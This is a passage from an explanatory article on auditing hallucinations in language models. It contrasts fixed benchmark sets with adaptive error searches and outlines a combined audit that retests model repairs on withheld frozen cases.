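This difference would be hard to detect with separate adaptive audits. If one model declined 30% of its questions and another declined 10%, the first might be more cautious, or its search might have found more obscure facts. HalluHunter's results would not show the difference at all, because it counts abstentions as errors.

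Researchers can also use a common test set to track a developer's models over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had lowered the hallucination rate on the earlier version of the test from 92% to 51%, with only a modest rise in accuracy. Since the questions were the same, most of the improvement must have come from guessing less often. By mid-November, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

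But a fixed set becomes less useful over time. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best accuracy was 39%. Ten months later it was 67%, and many questions no longer separated the leading models. Version 1.1 dropped those questions, corrected others and halved the set to 3,000 questions. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, so the update interrupted the record of scores over time that makes a fixed set valuable.

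The best models also leave few errors for a developer to study. Carbon's 5% comes to about 140 wrong answers across 42 topics, or between three and four per topic, which is hardly enough to recognise a failure mode, let alone confirm one. Adaptive rounds can concentrate questions on a suspected weakness until there are enough errors to understand it. It is less clear how much the search must respond to the particular model, since most of SEA's question sets were nearly as hard for other models as for their targets.

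### Combining fixed and adaptive tests

An auditor who needs both a comparison and a diagnosis can start with a fixed core of questions. Part of the core should be a random sample from a stated population, such as the questions users ask, not filtered by model errors. The rest can be hard questions that separate strong models from one another. The auditor can reasonably filter these by difficulty if the filter is based on the errors of many different models, but should report the two parts separately.

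The adaptive rounds come next, but the comparison excludes their failure rate. These rounds produce a list of suspected weaknesses, which the auditor tests on new questions and people check against reliable sources.

Once people have confirmed a failure mode, the auditor freezes the cases with their reference answers, sources and judging rules, and splits them at random into two halves. The developer uses one half to repair the model, and the auditor withholds the other for a retest. In the invented audit of capitals, suppose the developer receives the questions about Nigeria and Pakistan, and the auditor keeps the one about Morocco. If the repaired model correctly answers "Abuja" and "Islamabad" and still says "Casablanca" for Morocco, it has learned two facts but probably still tends to name the largest city. A real retest would need more than one withheld question, because a single correct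 answer could be luck.

The auditor should run the frozen cases on both the old model and the repaired one. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a set made up of failures will include some flukes. If the old model gets 20 of 100 frozen cases right on a second attempt and the repaired model gets 50 right, the repair accounts for about 30 of those 50.

A repair can also overcorrect. A model trained to avoid the largest city might start giving wrong capitals for Japan and France, where the largest city is the capital. The retest therefore needs similar questions that the old model answered correctly, and the fixed core can show whether the repair caused errors elsewhere. Neither is likely to reveal a new kind of error, so the auditor should run another adaptive search on the repaired model from new seeds.
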